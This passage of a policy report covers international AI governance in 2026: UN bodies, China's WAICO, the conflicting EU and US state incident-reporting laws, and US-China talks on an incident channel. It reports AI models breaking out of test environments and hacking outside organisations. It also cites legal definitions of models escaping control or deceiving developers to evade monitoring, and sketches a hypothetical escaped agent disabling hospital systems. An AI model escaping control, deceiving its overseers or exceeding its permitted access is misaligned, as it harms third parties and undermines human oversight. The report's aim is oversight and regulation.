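The EU bases its approach to AI on fundamental rights and product safety. Its AI Act requires sellers to show that risky systems meet set requirements, much as makers of machinery must. In May 2026 the EU ratified the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, the EU's representative asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom, while the American representative emphasised adoption and economic growth.

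China presents AI as a matter of development and sovereignty. In 2023 it proposed that every state decide for itself how to deploy AI and that the UN help spread the technology as a global public good. This position appeals to states that resent depending on American companies. It also protects China's controls on what models may output.

India and many African governments put access and capacity first: computing power, trained people, and systems that work in local languages. India's motto for the New Delhi text translates as "Welfare for all, Happiness for all", and the African Union subtitled its 2024 AI strategy *Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity*. The consultations before the Global Dialogue drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety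 first. The two priorities are less opposed than this ranking suggests, because a country without engineers or computing power cannot test a model. For its government, capacity may be the first step towards safety.

Britain's priority is security, as both its refusal in Paris and its institute's new name suggest.

Just Security argues that the American and Chinese AI plans of 2025 are more alike than their language suggests. Both governments want faster adoption at home, more exports and open-source models, and both treat safety as a real but secondary concern. These similarities do not necessarily help them work together, because governments that want to sell AI to the same third countries and write the technical standards those countries adopt are competing with each other.

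### One word, several meanings

The signatories in Paris called for AI that is "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They could agree on "ethical" because they did not have to define it. The Trump administration wants to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from federal guidance on AI risk, and uses government purchasing to discourage what it calls ideological bias. Chinese regulators require models to reflect core socialist values and to refuse questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown. European law treats discrimination, for example by software that sorts job applicants, as one of the main harms to prevent.

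These differences make joint tests hard to design. A model that avoids discussing Tiananmen meets a Chinese regulator's requirements but fails the standard that CAISI applied to DeepSeek. A test for unfair treatment of women in hiring would interest the EU but fall outside the British institute's focus, and the US government might see it as political. Evaluators can agree much more easily that a model should not help to make nerve gas. Differing values therefore push joint testing towards weapons and hacking, where governments agree on what counts as failure but are least willing to share their material.

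### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in March 2024. According to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024), the United States led the drafting, more than 120 other countries backed the text, and it passed without a vote. In August 2025 the Assembly created the two bodies that now do most of the UN's work on AI governance. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses existing research each year, and governments and others discuss it at the Global Dialogue.

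By February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members, the United States had turned against the project. It demanded a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Ukraine supported the panel but objected to a Russian nominee who, it said, managed a leading state-owned bank. The panel's supporters also wanted different things from it. China asked it to make capacity-building a core issue, while Britain spoke mostly about independence and rigour.

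The UN's AI panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations, arguing that these would politicise the evidence. The International AI Safety Report follows the same rule. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that governments need science that takes account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Leaving out recommendations protects the scientists' independence but meets the governments' need less well, since each government can draw its own conclusions or none.

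All 193 member states could take part in the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva that July. The United States sent only working-level officials. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which some participants saw the meeting as the first real chance for governments of the Global South, the world's poorer and emerging economies, to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract.

Consensus broke down further in late November 2026. Russia proposed a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and development, and a General Assembly committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, calls this the deepest institutional split on AI that the UN has recorded. The reasons states gave were more varied than this split suggests. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft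 after divided vote* (2026), the United States said the draft favoured particular technologies. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, objected mainly on procedural grounds, and the EU complained that Russia was trying to steer a separate UN review before it had properly begun. Mexico voted in favour but asked colleagues to respect the mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Many of the 57 states that voted against the draft had supported both bodies in February, so opposition to a UN role in AI cannot fully explain their votes.

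Governments' positions on the UN also vary from one area of AI to another. Russia, the sponsor of this draft, had earlier joined the United States in opposing UN resolutions on military AI, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports. The American delegation saw one of those resolutions as a step towards a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology.

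### China's cooperation organisation

China is also building its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. It had 38 founding members by November 2026, when China became the first to ratify the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Preparations for full operation were still under way.

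SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 of WAICO's members: 16 in Asia (where it counts Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). The list includes Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not the United States, Britain, Japan, India or any EU member state. Only Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the International Network, so almost no government can carry methods or findings between the two.

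Under the founding agreement, a council makes decisions, a secretariat carries them out, and non-members can become observers. The organisation's first priority is to build capacity through training, joint research and technical exchange. It will also match countries that need AI with suppliers and support the UN's work. Safety is among its stated aims, but testing frontier models is not among its three work priorities. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought the organisation was more about optics than clear commitments, and that few African states had joined. However, African states make up about a third of the members on SESEC's list. SESEC is concerned that the organisation, though open, may end up spreading Chinese standards because most members have limited technical capabilities of their own.

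### Who has no seat, or cannot use one

Before the Global Dialogue, most countries had no part in the main international efforts on AI. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI examined seven of these efforts outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none. The International Network has one member from Africa and none from Latin America.

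A seat in international talks is also of limited use without money and staff. Zambia abstained in the November vote because nobody had secured the resources poorer countries would need to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue. Delegates have to read technical papers, attend months of consultations and judge claims about models that their own universities may be unable to run. According to the UN panel, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, leaving around a tenth for all other countries.

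Civil society groups have complained of exclusion since the first summit, at Bletchley. Before it began, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to the British prime minister that the communities and workers most affected by AI had been marginalised. Companies have had better access. In June 2026 France brought executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies to a working lunch with the G7 leaders. The AI for Good Global Commission, which began work in July, includes heads of state, UN officials and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Civil society groups could speak in a plenary session at the Global Dialogue in Geneva, but this gave them far less influence than companies get from lunch with seven heads of government. The consultation results suggest that this matters for safety, since groups outside government were the ones that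 mostly ranked safety first.

### Small groups and large ones

Smaller groups are appealing because a firm clause is more likely to win agreement in them. If each government independently has a 95% chance of accepting the clause and all must agree, it has about a 60% chance of surviving among ten governments and about a 1% chance among 88. The odds are rarely that bad in real negotiations, where governments trade concessions and follow allies, but the summits fit the pattern. The International Network grew out of a statement that only ten countries and the EU made in Seoul. At their 2026 summit, the G7 leaders agreed on safety by design for children's use of AI and on joint action against AI-generated images of child abuse, both more definite than anything in the New Delhi text.

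Calcara and Meyers (2026), in *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security*, think a "club" of the EU, the United States and other like-minded democracies could eventually handle AI and economic security better than today's arrangements. They do not expect a grand agreement soon, because American export policy changes too often, EU members disagree about China, and Washington tends to see allies as customers. They suggest starting with regular talks and joint risk assessments.

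A smaller group does not help if its members still disagree or key governments are missing. G7 leaders left their own reporting framework for AI developers out of their final texts. Pax Silica, an American-led group on chip and AI supply chains, had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, but several participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues could not tell what it offered because it had no public plan. In September 2026, according to Mills, Finland and Norway led 22 countries in calling for mandatory tests of frontier models before release and raised the idea of an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models, did not sign, and neither did Britain. The main AI powers did support the New Delhi hosts' text, but it required nothing of them.

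Defenders of larger forums reply that rules made by a few will bind or affect many. At the UN in February 2026, Uruguay's representative, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, asked for frameworks that guarantee those countries fair inclusion in shaping AI governance. The argument also has a practical side. People can download an open-weight model and misuse it in a country that belongs to no club, and that country's officials will be less willing to report the incident or adopt a club's tests if they had no say in the reporting rules or the tests. They may also join a rival group. Some participants quoted by Tanner and colleagues feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would entrench a division of AI governance into two camps.

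The two approaches can be combined if small groups do the technical work and then open it to others. Scott and Pan recommend that the United States and Britain share the results of their advanced evaluations and that the Network admit more countries that already do such work. One participant in the discussion of the summer's summits saw the UN's role as coordinating existing institutions instead of creating new frameworks. The UN's current arrangements are short-term. The panel's members serve until February 2029, and the Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

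## How conflicting rules get in the way of joint work

Since 2023 the EU, China and three American states have each adopted their own laws that bind AI companies. Separate laws hinder joint work in several ways. The information a company gathers for one regulator may not be what another requires. A company may tell less to a regulator that can fine it than to an institute that only tests models. And governments that compete for AI companies may relax their rules, which lowers the minimum standard they could all agree on.

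### Six sets of rules

| | Whom the rules bind | Deadline for reporting an incident | Outside checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Act) | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for the most capable | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The regulator may evaluate models itself | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California (SB 53) | Developers of frontier models | 15 days | None required | $1 million per violation |
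| New York (RAISE Act) | Developers of frontier models made or used in the state | 72 hours | None required | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US federal government | No statute; White House orders to companies | None in statute | Voluntary tests before release | None in statute |
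| China | Providers of generative AI to the public in mainland China | Hours, under general cybersecurity rules | Government assessment before launch of many services | Fines under other laws; suspension of the service |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* share most of their wording. Both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" and gives its provider extra duties. A provider whose model falls between the two thresholds may have to report incidents to the EU but not to California. Both states require every frontier developer to report, but the fines for not reporting apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

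The laws differ most in what they count as an incident. California and New York list four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a weapon built with a model's help;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
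- a model deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

The EU's list of reportable incidents is wider than California's. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says it includes serious damage to property or the environment and violations of fundamental rights. If someone stole a copy of a model's weights and the theft hurt nobody, the company would not have to report it in California but might have to in the EU, as a serious cybersecurity breach. California's SB 53 also has a second definition of an incident, in its chapter protecting whistleblowers, which does cover a theft of weights that damages only property.

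Illinois largely copied the other two states and added the audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Lawyers and vendors disagree on when the law's other duties begin. Carahsoft says incident reporting begins in January 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the core requirements begin in January 2028.

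Congress has passed no equivalent law. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order aimed at overriding state AI laws. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding. State laws stay in force unless a court or Congress overturns them, so companies have to prepare for rules that the administration is trying to abolish.

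China's 2023 measures on generative AI mostly regulate what models output. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. The measures exempt research that does not reach the public. Companies report incidents under general cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, which give most network operators four hours to report a fairly serious incident.

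### One incident, several reports

Suppose an AI agent running on an American company's newest model escapes its operator's control and disables the computers of a hospital group in Ireland. A patient is injured. At 9 a.m. on Monday 6 March 2028, when all three state laws will apply, the company's engineers see enough in the logs to believe the model was responsible. The company has signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document that explains how to meet the AI Act's duties.

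| Latest time | Who must hear | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 March, 9 a.m. | A suitable police or safety authority | State laws: the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Wednesday 8 March | EU AI Office | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Thursday 9 March, 9 a.m. | New York's AI oversight office; Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general | None further |
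| Saturday 11 March | EU AI Office | Serious cybersecurity breach, but no such disruption |
| Tuesday 21 March | EU AI Office | Serious harm to health only |
| Tuesday 21 March | California's Office of Emergency Services | None further |

The law firm BCLP gives the EU's two-day and five-day limits, and ALLAI gives the 15-day limit. To know which applies, the company must decide within two days whether the damage is irreversible, which the hospital itself may not know. The state time limits also start at different moments. New York's can start when the company has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, while California's starts when the company "discovers" the incident, a word that SB 53 does not define. A cautious company would count both from Monday morning.

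The contents of the reports also differ. California and New York ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Signatories to the EU's code are also asked for the chain of events, the root cause and their response, and they must keep updating what they file. A company could send everyone the same long report, but that would give the American states details they had not asked for, some of them trade secrets.

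Once the reports arrive, the law limits where officials can send them. California may pass its report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", after strongly considering the risk to trade secrets and security. SB 53 does not mention other countries. New York may send its report to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, a phrase broad enough to include California or the EU. Under the AI Act, the Commission may exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The American company in this example sells nothing in China and does not have to report to Beijing. Britain's AI Security Institute, which may have the best specialists for this model, would have no right to receive any of the reports.

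Only the company is certain to have all the reports. California and New York both exempt them from public-records laws, which lets companies report candidly at less risk but keeps the details from university researchers. Outsiders will get yearly summaries without names, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. These can show how often incidents happen but are unlikely to help another developer find the same fault.

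### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Days later Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Both companies told the European Commission before they told the public, as Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

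The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Companies had owed it duties since August 2025, but the office could only engage with them informally until 2 August 2026 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). By late August the Commission had sent its first information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the hacks. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

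In early December the Commission was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It was also preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies at all. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by SpringLex, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". On that reading, a company testing an unreleased model has no obligations under the Act for what happens during the test. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the hacks could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act's text partly supports this view, since it requires providers to reduce systemic risks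 from a model's development as well as from its sale. It also says that the research exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But that provision is meant for planned trials, and it does not clearly cover an agent that gets onto the internet by accident. Whether the Act applies may depend largely on whether each model was already on sale.

Whether the exemption covers these tests would affect joint work. If it does, the EU has no right to be told about the tests in which developers are most likely to see a model misbehave. If it does not, a company that runs hard tests takes on a legal risk that a less careful rival avoids, and its lawyers may object to letting outside evaluators watch.

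The American state laws would probably have produced no incident report on the July hacks, since published accounts mention no injuries and nothing suggests damage near $1 billion. But those laws do cover some of what the EU's exemption may protect. Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and New York and Illinois ask for the same. California officials may therefore know more than EU officials about how a company uses an unreleased model, but less about a hack that the model carried out.

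### Fines and candour

A company that finds a fault has to weigh the cost of reporting it against the cost of hiding it. Suppose reporting carries a 20% chance of a €100 million fine, an expected cost of €20 million. If the company hides the fault and the regulator finds out, a fine of €150 million is certain. Hiding is then cheaper unless the chance of discovery is above about 13%. If the company deals instead with an institute that cannot fine anyone, both costs are zero, and it can consider whether the institute's experts might help.

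The fines differ in size and purpose. California and New York fine companies up to $1 million for a first violation, which can be failing to make a required disclosure, making a false statement or breaching their own safety framework. In the EU, a report could reveal that a company had failed to control a systemic risk, for which a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that nobody yet knows whether this will hold in practice.

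Some evidence fits the worry that companies are more guarded with regulators. The EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026, according to The Next Web. Anthropic had offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, an advisory body with no power to fine it under the AI Act, Agence Europe reports. Fear of fines is one possible explanation. Another is that Anthropic doubted the AI Office could protect or make good use of such a model. The office had about 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety.

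Since then, enforcement seems to have helped the Commission learn more. Both companies briefed it on the hacks days before its new powers took effect, and it obtained further answers once it could compel them. Companies can be fined for refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. They also have a reason to talk early. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said some developers had received no formal request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

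These cases are a poor test of whether fines make companies less candid, because the hacks had outside victims who could have gone public themselves. Discovery was therefore likely, and in the example above, fines encourage reporting when discovery is likely. But when only a few employees know about a near miss, fines could make a company less willing to report it, without anyone outside noticing. Four months of enforcement is too short a period to show whether this has happened.

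Disclosing more to the Commission also does not mean disclosing more to anyone else. On 9 October the AI Act's scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models. One member, Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN's panel. The Commission says all members have signed confidentiality declarations, so Bengio cannot take confidential material from one panel to the other.

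### Pressure to relax the rules

In September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests, and warned that it could burden the state's AI companies. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* recounts that OpenAI's chief strategy officer had said the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave. SB 53, which replaced it a year later, relies on disclosure.

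New York then brought its AI safety law closer to California's. Its governor reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its text with California's law, and the compromise used much of that law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* shows. These changes made it easier to follow both laws but weakened New York's, which had been the stricter of the two.

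New York kept its 72-hour deadline, and Illinois matched it and added audits, so the record does not show states simply competing to weaken their rules. Moving would also help a company less than its lobbyists imply, because New York's law covers models used in the state and the EU's covers models sold in the EU. To escape these laws, a company would also have to stop serving customers in those places.

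The EU faces pressure from the United States. Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under a different law. Calcara and Meyers expect that, unless its members unite, the EU will keep shaping its AI policy around commitments meant to avoid American tariffs and export controls.

### The case for variety, and attempts to join the rules up

Letting rules differ between places has advantages. A mistake in one law does less harm than the same mistake everywhere, voters in different places want protection from different things, and nobody yet knows which rules work best. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the dangers were too unclear in 2023 and 2024 for precise rules, which might have created pointless duties while missing the main risks. Anthropic therefore backed disclosure laws first, and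 in 2026 called for compulsory third-party testing.

American states are less useful for testing different rules than they look. California and New York define an incident identically but set different reporting deadlines. Mostly the same companies report to both states, and a company that has already reported to New York gains little by waiting for California's later deadline. In practice, the strictest deadline may become the national one.

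The EU's code of practice has done the most to align company practices. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. CSET says the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and could meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopt it. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, and xAI accepted only the safety chapter. The code can lead companies in several countries to use the same methods, but it does not oblige any other government to accept the results.

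Technical standards could do more to reconcile these rules, because existing laws already allow for them. California and New York require large developers to explain how they incorporate international standards into their safety frameworks, and the AI Act lets companies use approved European standards to show compliance. One standard for testing a model's biological abilities could therefore be used under all three laws. The people drafting it would first have to agree on the test methods that the International Network is still debating.

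Through a reporting framework launched in February 2025 for the G7, the OECD asks developers in all countries the same questions about how they manage risk and publishes their answers. The framework makes companies easier to compare, but it is voluntary and covers general practices instead of particular incidents. The OECD has separately proposed a common format for incident reports, which would help only if regulators built it into their own forms.

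Under **mutual recognition**, each government accepts the other's tests or reports as meeting its own requirements. California and New York have a one-way version. Either state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least equivalent to its own. If a company declares that it will follow the designated federal rule, the state treats it as compliant for as long as it does. A company that then breaks the federal rule also breaks state law. The White House's October 2026 order on incidents names no penalties, but if a state designated it, companies that had declared they would follow it would face state penalties for breaking it. Neither state can designate a foreign rule, so a company cannot report to the EU instead of California.

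Governments take time to accept each other's safety checks, even where the science is settled. In 2017 the EU and the United States agreed to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories. The American regulator first assessed the inspectors of every EU country, and did not finish until July 2019. Methods for testing frontier AI models are less settled, and CAISI, the obvious American partner, has instructions to resist foreign rules that the US government considers burdensome.

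The Illinois audits may be an easier place to start. An independent auditor will check each large developer's compliance every year, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Since California and New York require nearly the same safety frameworks, they could use those audits instead of paying for their own. The Commission could also read the public version, but it would need the company's consent or a confidentiality agreement with Illinois to see the redacted parts.

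## The United States and China: official talks and limits on researchers

Illinois and the European Commission could share an audit under one agreement, but the American and Chinese governments had no standing channel for exchanging information about AI safety until September 2026, when they agreed to set one up. Two months later, neither had said publicly who would staff it. Talks between these governments are the most important for AI safety because companies in the two countries build most frontier models, but they are also the talks in which the parties trust each other least. Scientists could do some of the work that officials cannot, but both governments have made it harder for them to meet, study together and share what they know.

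### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese diplomats held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and the meeting produced no joint statement. The two governments did not hold a second round before President Biden left office. Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this commitment, but neither proposed a way to verify it.

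AI did not return to the leaders' agenda until President Trump's summit with Xi in Beijing in May 2026, 18 months later. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) describes an agreement to hold new talks, with few details. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed a dialogue but did not formalise it.

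On 20 September, Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the AI dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Beijing had accepted by the end of Xi's state visit to Washington five days later. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the AI dialogue and the incident channel together as the seventh of eight outcomes in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

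| Meeting | What both governments announced | What only one announced or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | Complaints about each other's conduct |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | |
| Beijing, May 2026 | More talks on AI, with few details | |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | A first exchange on AI within the trade talks | US: a system of incident notices |
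| Washington, 23–25 September 2026 | A regular AI dialogue, with another exchange due in November; a channel for AI incidents | US: an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | | US: human involvement in military decisions that use AI |

The White House and the Chinese government gave slightly different accounts of the Washington summit. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese government as promising it "in November". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text still uses the term AI.

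The two governments' accounts differed more after the leaders met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and also that "no major military operation" should start without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These commitments differ, because a ship's defence system that shoots down an incoming missile on its own would break the first but probably not the second. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither. It reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, without referring to armed forces. Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military understanding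 would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Until Beijing confirms the understanding, it is best treated as the American account of what was said.

It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The governments had not set a separate date for it by 17 November, and neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Bessent's reported remarks mention it. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

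The 2026 talks come under a different part of government from the Geneva talks. China's commerce ministry described the New York exchange as the first on AI under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This has given AI a regular place in meetings that both leaders care about, which the Geneva talks did not do, but it also ties AI safety to tariffs. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, as Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If it collapses, the officials who would discuss AI incidents will also be handling disputes over soybeans and semiconductors.

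### What an incident channel would need

Bessent wants a channel through which either government could quickly warn the other about a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what should happen after an alert. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University whom Lim and Kok interviewed, says the channel would need designated contact points, a classification of incidents, and emergency procedures.

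A contact point has to be an office that is always open, with staff who can judge a technical report and reach someone with the power to act on it. Neither country has an obvious candidate. The US Treasury leads the talks but does not test models, CAISI tests models but does not handle military crises, and China's commerce ministry does not test models or handle military crises.

Classifying incidents is harder, because the two governments have to decide which ones they want to hear about. Besides the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI has disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an exercise in June 2026. Neither incident threatened China's national security, so a channel limited to such threats would not cover them, although Chinese developers might have learned from them how their own agents could fail. A broader channel would cover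 both, but each notice would also give a rival information about the sender's newest systems and about weaknesses that the rival's hackers might exploit.

Emergency procedures would set out what each side does after sending or receiving a notice. For example, the sender might have to stop the model and preserve its logs, and the receiver might have to wait for a second message before retaliating. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to American and Chinese experts in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

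A warning is useful only if the receiver believes it. Suppose Beijing detects an intrusion by an American AI agent and thinks an accident and an attack equally likely. If Washington would send a notice after 80% of accidents, but would also falsely report 20% of attacks as accidents, a notice raises the probability of an accident from 50% to 80%, and silence lowers it to 20%. The channel therefore makes Beijing more likely to read silence as a sign of an attack, which is dangerous if Washington is silent only because it has not yet heard about the accident.

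Companies are the most likely cause of such a delay, because their engineers will usually see the logs before any official does. Lim and Kok point out that private companies have no part in the proposal. Domestic rules could partly make up for this, since the White House's October order and China's cybersecurity rules both require companies to report incidents at home. But neither government has said which of those reports it would pass on, or whether a company could object. A company might also be slower to tell its own government about a near miss if it expected the news to reach the other government.

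### What earlier hotlines did

The usual model is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, thinks the two countries could follow this model if they avoid its limitations. The centres mostly handle routine messages, such as advance notices of missile launches, which treaties require in a fixed format. Their staff therefore use the equipment daily and know what a normal message looks like. Russia stopped sending the notices required by the New START nuclear treaty in 2023 but said it would still give notice of missile launches under an older agreement, so an established routine can survive even when relations are very bad.

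An AI channel would start without treaties, formats or routine messages. A closer precedent is the 2013 agreement between the United States and Russia to use their nuclear centres for cyber incidents too. The Obama administration used that link in 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The message got through, but it was a complaint about deliberate conduct, and the link gave the United States no way to make Russia admit anything.

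China's record with hotlines is worse. In 1999 American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, and the ministry said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. A telephone link existed in both cases. New equipment will not change the tendency of Chinese officials to treat answering calls as a political concession, when Americans treat it as a safety precaution.

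Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* for using an AI channel before there is a crisis, saying that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". A monthly message about minor incidents, even one with nothing to report, would at least show that someone was monitoring the channel. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. In September the two militaries promised a memorandum on crisis communication, which China's foreign ministry lists separately from the AI channel. It could also help, because an AI agent that disrupts a military network will cause a military crisis before anyone knows that AI is involved.

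### Chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, because training a frontier model takes large numbers of them. The best chip Chinese buyers can now get, with a licence, is Nvidia's second-tier H200. According to Bessent, they have ordered few because China is trying to build its own.

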